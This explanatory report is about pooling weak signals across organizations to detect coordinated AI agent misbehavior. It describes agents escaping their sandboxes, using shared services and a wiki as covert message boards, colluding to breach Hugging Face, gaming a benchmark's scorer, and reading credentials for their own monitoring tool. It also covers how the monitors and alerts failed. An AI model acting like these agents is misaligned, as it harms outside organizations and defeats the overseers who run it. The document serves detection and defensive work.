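# Pooling weak signals of coordinated AI misbehavior across organizations

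## What scattered weak signals are and why organizations would pool them

AI agents are programs built on large language models that carry out multi-step tasks on their own. They browse the web, write and run code, send messages and open accounts. Many organizations now run them, often as copies of the same few models. If several agents act together in a way nobody authorized, the traces can be scattered across many organizations, and each may have too few to notice the coordination. Pooling means combining reports or data from several organizations so that someone can analyze them together. Drug regulators and network-security teams have done this for decades, but the practice has barely begun for AI agents.

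In this hypothetical example, five organizations each have a minor incident in the same week. A hospital's scheduling agent opens an account on a public file-sharing site, and the IT staff assume it needed somewhere to put a large attachment. A shipping company's coding agent downloads a small software package that its task did not require, and the developers assume it was being too thorough. A university library finds 4,000 overnight searches in its catalogue, many of them long strings of text, and blames a broken web crawler. An accounting firm's agent leaves a test server running over the weekend. The moderator of a hobby forum deletes nine posts of gibberish as spam.

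Each of these explanations is reasonable, but the five events look connected when compared. The gibberish on the forum matches the strings in the library's search box, the package's documentation links to the forum, and a file in the hospital agent's new account contains the address of the accounting firm's server. Agents may have been leaving instructions in one place, reading them in another and running something in a third, or one developer's faulty test setup may have sent all five agents the same stray text.

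Each event in the example is an *anomaly*, something one organization notices that departs from what it expects of its systems. Each is also a *weak signal*, an anomaly that is slight evidence of coordinated AI action but does not establish it. *Coordinated AI action* is unauthorized behavior in which several AI agents serve a common end by communicating or acting on the same plan. The main alternative explanation is a *shared cause*, a common factor, such as a model update or the faulty test setup, that produces similar anomalies without coordination.

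Pooling weak signals can produce much stronger evidence if the signals are independent. Suppose each of the five observations is twice as probable if agents are coordinating as if they are not. One such observation should hardly change anyone's mind. If all five are independent, the factors multiply to 2⁵ = 32, which raises prior odds of 1 to 1,000 to about 1 to 31, or roughly a 3% chance. That is far from proof but enough to justify a few phone calls. The main danger of pooling is treating signals as independent when they share a cause. If one model update produced all five anomalies, they provide little more evidence than a single observation.

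A *clearing house* collects reports from many organizations, compares and analyzes them, and sends out warnings. The reports may come from developers, who build AI models, from deployers, who run them in their own business or service, or from bystanders like the forum moderator.

A *near miss* is an event that could have caused harm but did not. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, count both near misses and harmful events as incidents, and *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), on incident reporting for agents, treats near misses as a valuable source of learning. A weak signal can be less serious than a near miss. The moderator who deleted nine posts saw nothing that could have hurt anyone, so a system that collected only harms and near misses would not have included them.

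The last basic term is the *denominator*, the amount of AI use from which the reported events came. Without it, counts mislead. The Loss of Control Observatory, a monitoring project with UK government funding, counted more than 300 incidents in July 2026 of AI systems escaping control, lying or ignoring instructions. That was nearly double the June figure, according to OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026). Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, point out that a raw count mixes changes in how agents behave, how much people use them and how much people post about them. A partial remedy is to compare the count with a measure of public attention. Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026), in *Scheming in the wild*, searched more than 183,000 transcripts that users had shared online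 and found 698 incidents in which an AI system covertly pursued goals of its own or behaved in a related way. Monthly incidents grew 4.9-fold over the study's six months, while posts discussing the subject grew 1.7-fold. Publicity alone therefore probably does not explain the rise, though growth in the use of agents still might.

### A real case of scattered traces

A real case from mid-2026 closely resembles the invented week. Thousands of agents that identified themselves as OpenAI models used a small German wiki as a message board, where they shared answers to timed research tasks and a way around a restriction on their network access. *Quantifying Collusion Among Autonomous LLM Agents* (Murtuza, 2026) puts the traffic at roughly 18,000 posts over six weeks. The wiki's volunteer moderator found the posts on June 2, treated them as spam and spent weeks deleting them by hand. The Nightingale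 Collective, a group of independent researchers, did not publish an account of what the posts were until September 4.

More traces then turned up elsewhere, and most were small. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say*, lists close to 30 edits on a high school teacher's chemistry wiki and more than 100 messages on plain text-sharing sites. At Vanderbilt University, a public statistics page showed tens of thousands of hits on one campus news address. Agents also found access keys left exposed online and used them to query an FBI site for public crime statistics. A teacher who saw only the wiki edits would have no reason to connect them to the FBI queries.

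A crude form of pooling connected these places. Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, an independent researcher in Germany, gave the Nightingale data to an AI agent and told it to look for the odd names and repeated phrases the wiki agents had used. Within hours of the report's release, Wiedermann-Möller was sharing sites that the report had not mentioned, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026). A volunteer group on the chat service Discord soon traced likely activity to at least 14 websites. Most finds were a handful of posts, and nobody has independently confirmed much of it. The volunteers also had a large advantage because one big discovery had already given them the names and phrases to search for, whereas an early-warning system would have to start from the 30 edits.

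In *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) list 12 kinds of observable trace that an AI system outside human control might leave, from network traffic at cloud providers to procurement records. They found no single institution with all the kinds of expertise needed to interpret these traces. In *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) conclude that no one actor can see all the potential signs of harm, because the signs are spread across cloud providers, partner companies and the makers of downstream applications.

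### Three forms of coordination and the traces they leave

**Agents that communicate** leave messages, but not always in obvious places. The wiki agents wrote in the open. Redwood Research found that the agents that attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026 also coordinated on an unsanctioned message board. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) adds less visible channels: shared memory, the parameters an agent passes to its software tools, and messages hidden in ordinary text. Even open messages are easy to miss. When Murtuza searched the wiki data for everyday words such as "message", "send" and "reply", he found 33 edits. A search for the agents' own vocabulary ("relay", "cohort", "timer") returned 4,320, nearly a third of the total.

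**Copies of one model that act alike without communicating** leave no messages. With the same training and similar tasks, they may pick the same website or the same workaround, and if those acts serve one end, they amount to a plan that nobody had to transmit. The nearest evidence comes from economics experiments, cited by Murtuza, in which pricing programs that each learned independently settled on collusive prices with no channel between them. Those programs did meet repeatedly in the same market, so the result does not show that copies with no contact would do the same. The traces are in behavior, such as prices, bids or resource use that stay suspiciously steady across agents. This form of coordination is the hardest to tell from a shared cause. If a hundred copies crash on the same badly formatted date, they have a bug in common. A shared bug might also explain why a hundred copies all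 send passwords to the same outside server, but those acts fit together toward an end, which is a reason to look further.

**Agents directed by one human operator** can coordinate without messaging each other or running on the same model. Their behavior is unauthorized in the sense that the developer, or the owners of the systems they enter, never agreed to it. They can be linked by what the operator reuses, such as payment details, access keys, login addresses and the wording of instructions. Model providers and cloud companies hold most of this information, and the affected organizations see little of it. Those organizations may still notice infrastructure habits, such as a preference for certain domains or a default cloud provider, which Bollinger and colleagues rate as moderately feasible to detect. To outsiders, agents directed by one person can look just like agents that found each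 other. Axios reported that the volunteers who traced the wiki agents across the web could read the posts but, for most of the new sites, could not tell who was running the agents.

### Four practices to borrow from

Drug-safety reporting is the oldest large-scale attempt to find patterns in individually doubtful reports. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) collects reports of adverse events, medication errors and quality complaints from health professionals, patients and manufacturers to detect side effects that clinical trials missed. *VigiBase*, the World Health Organization's counterpart, collects reports from the countries in its monitoring program and held over 40 million at the end of 2024. A doctor needs only a suspicion to file a report. A drug's appearance on the FDA's quarterly list, *New Safety Information or Potential Signals of Serious Risks*, means that the agency is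 evaluating a possible problem, not that the drug caused it. These reports lack a denominator, which is their main weakness. The FDA warns that they can't be used to calculate how often a side effect occurs, partly because publicity affects how many people report.

Syndromic surveillance means tracking symptoms to detect an outbreak before laboratories confirm diagnoses. Hospitals send health departments each emergency patient's initial complaint, often within a day, and some departments add pharmacy sales or school absences. One cough is almost no help in identifying which disease is spreading, but an unusual number of coughs across a city may help a good deal. Mengesha and colleagues compare AI systems to pathogens because both reach populations of unknown size and reporting on both is patchy. The comparison is limited because a virus does not respond to the person counting cases. The wiki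 agents did respond to the moderator, and Murtuza found 62 edits in which they recreated a page after a deletion.

The first computer emergency response team opened at Carnegie Mellon University in 1988, after a self-spreading program called the Morris worm disabled a good part of the early internet. These teams collect reports of break-ins, samples of malicious software and newly found flaws from companies, network operators, researchers and each other, so that they can detect an attack that is hitting several victims and warn the next ones. Their most useful tool for pooling weak signals is the *indicator*, a specific trace, such as an account name or a host name, that can show that two reports concern the same actor. *Beyond Predictable Paths* notes that security reporting assumes a malicious attacker and a victim whose system was vulnerable. With AI agents, however, the "attacker" may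 be a product that a respectable company is running in good faith.

AI incident reporting is the youngest of the four. The AI Incident Database, which Sean McGregor began in 2018, and the OECD's incident monitor both aim to record harms that AI systems have caused or nearly caused. Both draw mainly on news stories, though the AI Incident Database also takes submissions from the public. Laws in the European Union and California now require some companies to report incidents, but only the most serious ones. According to Sidhu and colleagues, AI has no widely adopted counterpart to the near-miss surveillance that is routine in mature high-risk industries.

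### Learning from harm is a different job from early warning

McGregor (2026), in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, describes the AI Incident Database as a remedy for the lack of a "collective memory", which left companies repeating each other's mistakes. A database of past incidents can be compiled slowly, and it works best with complete reports in which the harm and the system responsible are both known. Early warning has to rely on fragments of evidence, before anyone knows whether they amount to an incident.

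The OECD monitor has two entries for the German wiki incident, both dated September 4, 2026, the day the story broke and three months after the moderator first saw the posts. OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Wiki for Covert Coordination* (2026) places the incident in spring 2024, and OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Programming Wiki to Evade Detection* (2026) dates its start to May 2023. Both summaries are AI-generated, and both dates are wrong by two years or more. Such errors may be tolerable to someone studying what agents can do, but someone trying to match the wiki posts with a burst of traffic at Vanderbilt needs accurate dates.

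Incident databases are slow and selective because of how they collect reports, so more careful editing would not fix either problem. Shaffer Shane and colleagues observe that reports can take days, weeks or months to enter these databases, whereas an emergency response may need information within hours or minutes. They also observe that news coverage favors dramatic harm over technical oddities. Intelligence agencies instead decide in advance which developments would precede an attack, then watch for them. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Something Mysterious Is Happening* applies this method to AI, listing seven patterns of behavior that could signal a progression toward loss of control. Incident databases remain useful because past cases suggest what to watch for.

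### Late detection and false alarms

Anyone who designs an early-warning system has to trade late detection against false alarms. When detection is late, the agents carry on in the meantime, as they did on the wiki. A false alarm takes up investigators' time and may lead a hospital to switch off an agent it depends on. After enough false alarms, organizations stop reporting or stop reading the warnings. Sidhu and colleagues expect that balancing sensitivity against the burden of alerts will get harder as AI systems and their monitors multiply.

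If a clearing house checks the reports from each of 2,000 deployers once a day, and each check has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a false alert, it will get about two false alerts a day. A stricter rule that lowers the chance to 1 in 100,000 would produce one about every 50 days, but a quiet scheme would have to grow much larger before any check detected it.

False alarms can also come from the analysis itself. Murtuza's first statistical test on the wiki data appeared to show strong coordination between agents, because the program had kept only pairs of edits by different agents before testing whether different agents were editing together. The test would have shown coordination in any data, so a clearing house that relied on it would have raised an alarm over any busy website. The corrected test found that edits by the same agent tended to cluster in time. It did not find coordination between agents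 by that measure, even though their messages leave little doubt that they were coordinating, so a clearing house that relied only on this test might have missed the wiki.

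## The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face: who saw what, and when

Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's production systems. Hugging Face shut them out on July 13, but neither company realized until July 20 that the agents were OpenAI's. Both companies have since published detailed accounts, so it is much clearer who noticed each sign and how they interpreted it than in the German wiki case.

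OpenAI's technical report of August 26 covers the whole period from the first stray file to the cleanup, and it is almost the only evidence about the early warnings inside the company. For *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) studied the agents' messages and transcripts on OpenAI's premises. Two of them work for the evaluation group METR and one for Redwood Research. Nearly all their material dates from July 7 to 13, and their agreed scope excluded OpenAI's handling of the incident.

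### What the agents did

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark that tests whether an agent can find and exploit flaws in software. It intended each agent to work alone in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer with no direct internet access. The sandboxes shared one service, a store of software packages called Artifactory. Agents found they could leave notes for each other there, and later found they could reach the internet through it.

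Many of the agents were stuck on tasks that may have had no solution. The benchmark had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. The main board began on July 8 with one agent's request for help, and more than 50 agents found it within a few hours. By July 13, according to Wijk and colleagues, about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had joined the attack on Hugging Face. Some agents looked for credentials, others tested ways to get in, and a few assigned work to the rest.

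The agents collected login credentials that people had left exposed on the internet. They took over a sandbox belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company, and used it to enter Hugging Face. There, they ran commands on 41 of the production workers that process datasets, gained administrator rights over internal systems and copied private code. According to Hugging Face, the only customer content they reached was five datasets that appeared to relate to ExploitGym and a similar benchmark.

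### The signs in order

The table follows OpenAI's technical report, supplemented by Hugging Face's accounts for July 11 to 16.

| Date (2026) | Sign | Who saw it | How they read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Around May 26 | An agent uses a message board, and agents reach the internet without permission | An internal OpenAI team | Leaders handling the July outage were still unaware of the board |
| June 27 | Alert about agents scanning the internal network | OpenAI's on-call responders | Part of an ExploitGym run, which did not need to stop |
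| July 4–5 | Artifactory fails under heavy agent activity, and an administrator-level compromise comes to light | OpenAI's incident responders | A security breach of one service, which they rebuilt |
| July 6 | OpenAI reports the flaw behind the compromise | JFrog, the maker of Artifactory | Reached JFrog as a software vulnerability |
| July 7 | Cybersecurity evaluations resume | OpenAI | Problem believed fixed |
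| July 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face and spread through its systems | Hugging Face's security tools, then its staff | Alerts ranked too low at first; staff cut off access on July 13 |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the attack | The public, including OpenAI | An autonomous AI attacker running on an unknown model |
| July 17 | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer | Both companies | OpenAI as a possible victim |
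| July 19 | Alert about unusual activity by accounts tied to Artifactory | OpenAI's responders | Connected to ExploitGym, with no known link to Hugging Face |
| July 20 | Credentials, a host name and an outside account match | Both companies | One incident |

OpenAI's three alerts, on June 27, July 5 and July 19, all fell on weekends, as did the first two days of the intrusion.

### What OpenAI knew before the attack

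On May 12, an agent in a training run posted the first note on the original message board, asking whether anyone had a file that its task was missing. Two weeks later, agents used Artifactory to reach the internet. An internal team noticed some of this around the time it happened. Yet OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a summary published with the technical report, acknowledges that the leaders who dealt with the July outage were unaware of the board.

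Responders to the June 27 alert traced the scanning to an ExploitGym run and saw that its agents were using Artifactory as an improvised message board and to move through the network. The on-call staff still advised that the run could continue. OpenAI does not give their reasons. One plausible explanation is that ExploitGym exists to make agents hack things, so network scanning could have looked like expected behavior. The day before the alert, agents had obtained administrator access to Artifactory and created accounts for themselves.

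A week later the agents' activity brought Artifactory down. Responders found an unauthorized account and altered settings, took the service offline and revoked the agents' credentials. They rebuilt it without the shared login that agents had exploited and blocked the flaw they knew about. The rebuild incidentally erased the message board. OpenAI believed it had solved the problem, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026).

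The fix held for about a day after the evaluations resumed. Agents reached the internet again at 00:06 UTC on July 8 and had a new message board that afternoon. The responders had closed specific holes, but the new runs still gave agents a shared service and tasks they could not solve honestly. Some of the agents also ran on a model that had been in training while the first board existed. OpenAI's later review found that this kind of training had rewarded improvised communication, which probably made agents quicker to think of leaving messages in Artifactory.

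OpenAI judges these events slightly differently in its two publications of August 26. In the technical report, it concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", while in the summary it writes "should have". In *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, Forlini (2026) reads the technical report as clear evidence that OpenAI's monitoring was inadequate. That is a fair description of the evaluation itself, where nobody was monitoring the agents' reasoning, but it doesn't explain June 27, when the monitoring tool raised an alert and people investigated it.

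### Would current monitoring have caught it?

OpenAI says its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. The system reads an agent's chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before acting. OpenAI already used such monitors on many training runs and most internal coding work, but not on these evaluations.

The claim is plausible because the agents were so explicit that a monitor would hardly need subtle inference to flag what they wrote. One wrote of the message board, "This is wild, multi-agent coordination, clearly infrastructure hacking."

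The claim is also retrospective. OpenAI used what it had learned from the incident to make its monitors better at recognizing this kind of behavior, so they should be expected to do well on the same incident. A new case with less talkative agents would be a harder test. OpenAI published no false-alarm rate with the claim, so we can't tell how many other pages the team would have received that week. It also didn't say exactly when the page would have gone out. "More than a day" before the breach could still be well after July 8, when the agents regained internet access.

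A page is also useful only if someone acts on it. Under OpenAI's new rules, responders to the most severe alerts are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Making a pause the default might have mattered more on June 27 than an extra alert.

### What Hugging Face saw

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, reports that automated detection exposed the compromise through the correlation between several security alerts, which the company used a language model to sort.

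Hugging Face published a longer, less flattering timeline on July 27. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, several layers of security tools produced signals, but the system did not raise their priority as it should have, and the signals were not connected while the attack was under way. The security vendor Anzenna instead concludes from the same timeline that the tools correlated the signals correctly but never paged anyone. In both readings, the alerts did not get the urgency they needed. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a severe signal pages someone within minutes on any day of the week.

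Rob T. Lee, the former chief of research at the security training organization SANS, co-wrote a post-mortem of the attack. He describes the earliest signs, the agents' reconnaissance, as a series of low-confidence probes. Nobody would have escalated any one of them on its own.

*More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) reproduces the summary of the July 27 timeline. Investigators recovered about 17,600 actions taken between 02:28 UTC on July 9 and 14:14 UTC on July 13. By noze's daily count, about 4,900 took place on July 9 and 10, before the agents had broken into Hugging Face, and nearly 7,700 on July 11 alone. The agents were therefore inside Hugging Face's systems for about two and a half of the four and a half days.

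Hugging Face could reconstruct the first two days only because its staff, while fighting off the intrusion, happened to retrieve some of the agents' logs from the outside sandbox the agents were using as a base. Hugging Face's own systems could not have recorded what the agents did elsewhere.

The two companies' timelines agree on the main sequence but differ in some details. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* reports that Hugging Face puts the first command with full administrator rights on the outside sandbox at 04:01 UTC on July 9. OpenAI's table shows agents first running code there at 08:30 and lists the first confirmed administrator rights at 11:34. The earlier time looks more likely, because OpenAI's table also shows agents sharing complete instructions for taking over the sandbox at 03:32. Differences of a few hours don't change the main sequence here, but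 they could mislead a clearing house that matched reports by time alone.

The broad agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks because OpenAI contributed to Hugging Face's timeline. The end date has some separate support, since Wijk and colleagues found in the agents' transcripts that the agents lost access to Hugging Face on July 13.

Hugging Face had a record of the agents' actions and inferred that they were trying to steal the benchmark's solutions. Wijk and colleagues could read the agents' reasoning, which OpenAI held, and found that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked. The agents could already produce the answers and were trying to make sure the scorer would accept them.

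### How the two companies found the link

On July 16 Hugging Face did not know whose agents had attacked it. In its disclosure, it considered two possibilities: a commercial model with its safeguards defeated, or a freely downloadable model without any. It did not mention that an AI company might have lost control of a test. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* recounts that Hugging Face had reported the intrusion to law enforcement five days before OpenAI publicly accepted responsibility.

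The next day, July 17, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. At that point, neither company recognized that OpenAI's own agents had carried out the attack.

OpenAI's monitoring tool raised its next alert at 12:03 UTC on July 19, about unusual activity by accounts tied to Artifactory. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool itself.

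The investigation led to an account at an outside file-storage service, which OpenAI calls Organization 1. Agents had been using the account to store data and tools. Responders found credentials for Hugging Face there, and on July 20 they contacted the company to have them revoked. Hugging Face replied that it had already revoked them in response to an attack on its systems. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, reconstructs the exchange from a talk OpenAI gave at a security conference and identifies this reply as the moment OpenAI realized that the two incidents were the same.

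Three indicators matched:

- **Credentials.** Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials that OpenAI found.
- **A host name.** The network name of OpenAI's Artifactory service appeared in Hugging Face's investigation.
- **An outside account.** Both investigations had come across the same account at Organization 1.

The three clues differ in strength as evidence of a common incident. The agents had found some Hugging Face credentials on public web pages, where an unrelated intruder could also have found them, and OpenAI writes only that the shared credentials made a common incident "possible". The storage account is stronger evidence because both investigations had found their attacker using it, although its login had also leaked. The host name is probably the strongest because it belonged to an internal OpenAI service and could be traced directly to the company.

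The companies compared indicators only because one of them wanted some passwords changed, but the host name could have revealed the link sooner. OpenAI's staff would have recognized the name of their own server without any investigation. If Hugging Face had already found it by July 17 and had mentioned it in reply to OpenAI's inquiry, the match might have taken minutes.

### What other services could have seen

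The agents left traces at several other organizations, of which Modal's customer probably had the most evidence. Modal's technology chief told Reuters, in a statement quoted in Willison (2026), that the customer had published a page that let anyone on the internet run code in its sandboxes. From July 9, the customer's logs could have contained unfamiliar commands and a stream of outgoing requests. Modal itself was in a weaker position to notice the attack, because nobody had broken its platform and a company that rents out sandboxes would expect some customers to run odd code.

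**Organization 1 and its account holder** could have noticed new uploads from July 9 onward. The account holder was better placed to know they were unauthorized, since the service's records would have shown a valid login and files being uploaded to a public repository. OpenAI found no evidence of damage to the service beyond the use of that one account.

**Smaller web services** each saw less of the attack. In a statement first published on July 21, OpenAI (2026) lists sites for sharing text, capturing web requests and taking screenshots, none of which the agents had to break into. According to noze, the agents used more than a hundred throwaway addresses at one request-capture service. Such services exist to provide these addresses, so no single one would have stood out, though the number might have. The agents also used accounts at four outside services during the incident, one as a relay,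 one for storage and two only to read data.

**Hugging Face and some of its users** could have noticed misbehavior by OpenAI's agents as early as May 26, more than six weeks before the intrusion. That day, the agents used exposed Hugging Face credentials to create a repository and set up a relay on the site. They also asked for access to two restricted benchmark datasets. Anyone who checked could have seen a repository they had not created or an access request from an unexpected account. OpenAI attributes this activity to an unrelated research workload and has no evidence that it was part of the July attack. It would still have been a useful weak signal, because the agents were doing much of what they did in July on a small scale.

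### Three different failures

**People saw a sign and decided that it did not require them to stop.** In the clearest example, on June 27, the responders knew the most important facts, that there was a message board and that agents were moving through the network, yet the run continued. The July 5 response was much more vigorous, but it addressed the compromised server and not why the agents had compromised it. Better data from other organizations would probably not have changed either decision. A rule that unauthorized communication between agents is in itself a reason to pause might have, and OpenAI says it is now writing escalation rules that cover such communication.

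**A sign did not reach the people responsible.** The May observation had not reached the leaders who handled the July outage, and may never have left the team that made it. The June 27 finding did not reach them in a usable form either. Eight days after OpenAI's own responders had identified a message board, the leaders investigating the same service did not know about it. Hugging Face had a similar problem when its tools raised alerts that did not bring in responders in time. The remedies are internal: a shared incident log, a named person who receives such reports, and alerts that wake someone up.

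**Different organizations held different parts of the evidence.** Pooling is meant to fix this problem, which applies here mainly from July 9 onward. Hugging Face knew that AI agents had attacked it but not whose they were. OpenAI knew that its agents had compromised Artifactory but not what they had done outside OpenAI. The logs that connected these two pieces of evidence were on a sandbox belonging to a third organization's customer.

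Pooling would therefore have helped less than the scale of the incident suggests. Every sign that OpenAI saw before July 8 was inside OpenAI. A clearing house could have used those signs only if OpenAI had reported them, and staff who saw no need to stop the run on June 27 were unlikely to report it to outsiders.

A match on July 16 or 17 would have come too late for Hugging Face, which had already shut the agents out. It could still have helped OpenAI, whose agents kept attacking the company's internal network until July 19, when they gained full control of a research cluster. To protect Hugging Face, a clearing house would have had to connect the signs of July 9 and 10 within about two days: unusual commands in a Modal customer's sandbox, uploads to a stranger's storage account and a few faint probes.

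## Why each organization explains its own part away

An engineer who sees one odd command or a few faint probes will usually attribute them to something ordinary, and will usually be right. This is true at each site, even when the combined signs from all sites would be alarming.

### When a site is right to dismiss an anomaly

Suppose the odds that coordinated AI action is under way this month are 1 to 10,000. If it is, 30% of sites will see a certain anomaly, such as an agent opening an account it has no use for. If it is not, 10% of sites will still see the anomaly for ordinary reasons, and this is the *background rate*. The *likelihood ratio* is 30% divided by 10%, or 3, so the anomaly is three times as probable with coordinated action as without it.

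Bayes' rule gives the new odds as the old odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio:

1/10,000 × 3 = 3/10,000

A site that finds the anomaly should therefore still put the chance of coordinated action at about 0.03%. If every such site opened a full investigation, about 3,300 investigations would find nothing for each one that found coordinated action. At two working days each, that is more than 6,600 days of work per discovery, so on these figures declining to investigate is a sound decision.

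The decision not to investigate is sound, at least for the site, because most of the benefit of an early discovery would go to other organizations and the site has little reason to consider their losses. A short report to a clearing house takes far less work than an investigation, so it can be worth sending even about an anomaly that the site is right not to pursue.

Now suppose 12 sites report the anomaly and their observations are independent. The likelihood ratios multiply to 3¹² = 531,441, which raises the odds of coordinated action from 1:10,000 to about 53:1, a probability of 98%, even though none of the sites had grounds for concern on its own.

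### Counting the sites that found nothing

That 98% is badly misleading if other sites looked for the anomaly and did not find it. Suppose 40 sites looked and 28 found nothing. A site finds nothing 70% of the time if there is coordinated action and 90% of the time if there is none, so each of these negative reports has a likelihood ratio of 0.7/0.9, or about 0.78. One such report lowers the odds only slightly, but 28 of them lower the odds more than a thousandfold:

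1/10,000 × 3¹² × (0.7/0.9)²⁸ ≈ 0.047

Odds of 0.047 to 1 are a probability of about 4.5%. Sixteen negative reports would have been enough to make coordinated action less likely than not.

The 40 reports are still strong evidence. The sites found 12 anomalies, about as many as coordinated action would produce, while ordinary causes would produce about 4. The reports raise the odds of coordination by a factor of 467, and those odds remain low only because they were so low to begin with.

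A 4.5% chance may well justify some action. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* (Blum and Paté-Cornell, 2018) models an intelligence analyst's choice between warning now and waiting for more information. The analyst weighs the harm of a false alert against the harm of a missed one, and considers how much lead time a response needs. In such a model, it can be right to warn of an attack even when it is unlikely. If a clearing house put the chance at 4.5%, asking the 12 sites for their logs would take little enough effort to be justified, but telling 40 companies to switch off their agents would be hard to defend.

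A clearing house that receives only positive reports can't do this calculation, because it doesn't know how many of the other 28 sites looked. If none of them looked, the odds are still 53 to 1. If 14 looked and found nothing, the odds are about 1.6 to 1. Sites in a pool therefore need to report explicitly when they looked and found nothing.

It also needs to know how well each site searched. If every site's check catches only half of the anomalies present, a negative report has a likelihood ratio of 0.85/0.95, or about 0.89. With 12 positive and 28 negative reports, the final odds are about 2.4 to 1 instead of 0.047 to 1. A negative report from a site that keeps no logs provides no evidence, so a useful negative report states what the site searched for, in which logs and over what period.

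Silence can be a sign of danger. In the weeks before the attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941, US naval intelligence stopped hearing radio traffic from Japan's aircraft carriers and assumed they were in home waters. Blum and Paté-Cornell treat the silence as a signal and conclude that it carried considerable information, which analysts misinterpreted. A fleet planning a surprise attack has good reason to keep quiet. Similarly, a site where a busy agent suddenly stops writing to its log should not be counted as one where nothing happened.

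### When twelve reports are worth one

The multiplication is valid only if the observations are independent once we know whether there is coordinated action, meaning that what one site saw doesn't help us predict what another site saw. This condition fails if the observations share a cause other than coordination.

Suppose there is also a 1% chance this month of a faulty model update that makes the anomaly appear at 30% of sites without any coordination. The update and coordinated action would produce the same pattern of reports, so collecting more such reports cannot help distinguish them, and the update was about 100 times more likely to begin with. Including this possibility lowers the probability of coordinated action from 98% to about 1% given the 12 positive reports alone, and from 4.5% to 0.8% given all 40 reports. Given all 40, the probability of a faulty update is about 82%.

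Other kinds of dependence are more mundane. Several sites may get the same false alert from the same monitoring product. A news story may prompt everyone to look in the same week, or a deployer and its supplier may both report the same event. Negative reports can be dependent too. If all 28 sites rely on a monitor that can't see the anomaly, their negative reports together are worth no more than one site's, and perhaps nothing. A clearing house can test for dependence between sites, as a later section explains, but only if the reports include details such as the model version and the monitoring tool.

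### How organizations lose sight of warnings

In the examples so far, each site weighed its anomaly correctly before setting it aside. Historians and sociologists who study disasters have found that people often don't weigh warning signs at all.

In *Pearl Harbor* (1962), Wohlstetter, a historian at the RAND Corporation, borrowed the terms "signal" and "noise" from communications engineering. A signal is a sign of the danger that is actually coming, and noise is everything that points elsewhere or nowhere. Wohlstetter worked largely from the records of the congressional inquiry into the attack and found that Washington had a great deal of information, but it was scattered over several agencies. Some of it got lost among signs of a Japanese advance to the south or into Siberia. Bureaucracy slowed some of it, and secrecy rules kept some from people who needed it. The commanders in Hawaii, for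 example, were not on the short list to receive decoded Japanese diplomatic messages.

The last hour before the attack on Pearl Harbor shows the problem on a small scale. At about 6:45 a.m., the destroyer *Ward* attacked a submarine near the harbor entrance and reported it to the Navy. Officers had dealt with many false submarine sightings, so they asked for confirmation. Shortly after 7:00, Army radar operators saw a large group of aircraft approaching. The lieutenant on duty was expecting American bombers from California and told them not to worry. Both responses were reasonable, but when the bombs began to fall shortly before 8:00, neither service had told the other what it had seen.

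Pooling brings scattered information together, but it collects everyone's noise along with their signals, and it won't help analysts who are looking for the wrong thing. In the foreword to Wohlstetter's book, the economist Thomas Schelling attributes the danger to "a poverty of expectations", a preoccupation with familiar threats at the expense of likely ones. In another passage, quoted in SKMurphy's *Thomas Schelling on Strategic Surprise* (2018), he also describes dangers that everyone assumes somebody else is handling. A deployer may assume that the developer is watching for coordination between copies of its model, while the developer assumes that a deployer would notice anything strange in its own business.

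In *The Organizational and Interorganizational Development of Disasters* (1976), the sociologist Barry Turner compared the official inquiries into three British disasters and found that each disaster followed what he called an incubation period. Over months or years, events accumulated that contradicted what people believed about the hazards around them. Nobody put these events together, because the same beliefs determined what people paid attention to. Turner's book *Man-Made Disasters* (1978) extended the analysis to more than 80 accident reports.

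One of the three disasters was at Aberfan in Wales, where a heap of coal waste slid onto a school and nearby houses in 1966 and killed 144 people, 116 of them children. Residents had complained for years, mainly about the fine, wet waste known as tailings. Their worry eased when the National Coal Board stopped dumping tailings on the heap, but the heap was still unstable. Turner calls this a decoy, meaning that people deal with a visible problem and stop looking for the dangerous one behind it.

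Turner also found that organizations dismissed warnings from outsiders. In 1968 an express train hit a long, slow road transporter on an automatic level crossing at Hixon in Staffordshire, killing 11 people. The haulage company had written to British Rail after a near miss at another automatic crossing in 1966, but British Rail dismissed the letter. The warning had reached another organization, as it would in a pooling system, but it led to no change. A clearing house needs someone with the duty and the technical knowledge to take reports from outsiders seriously.

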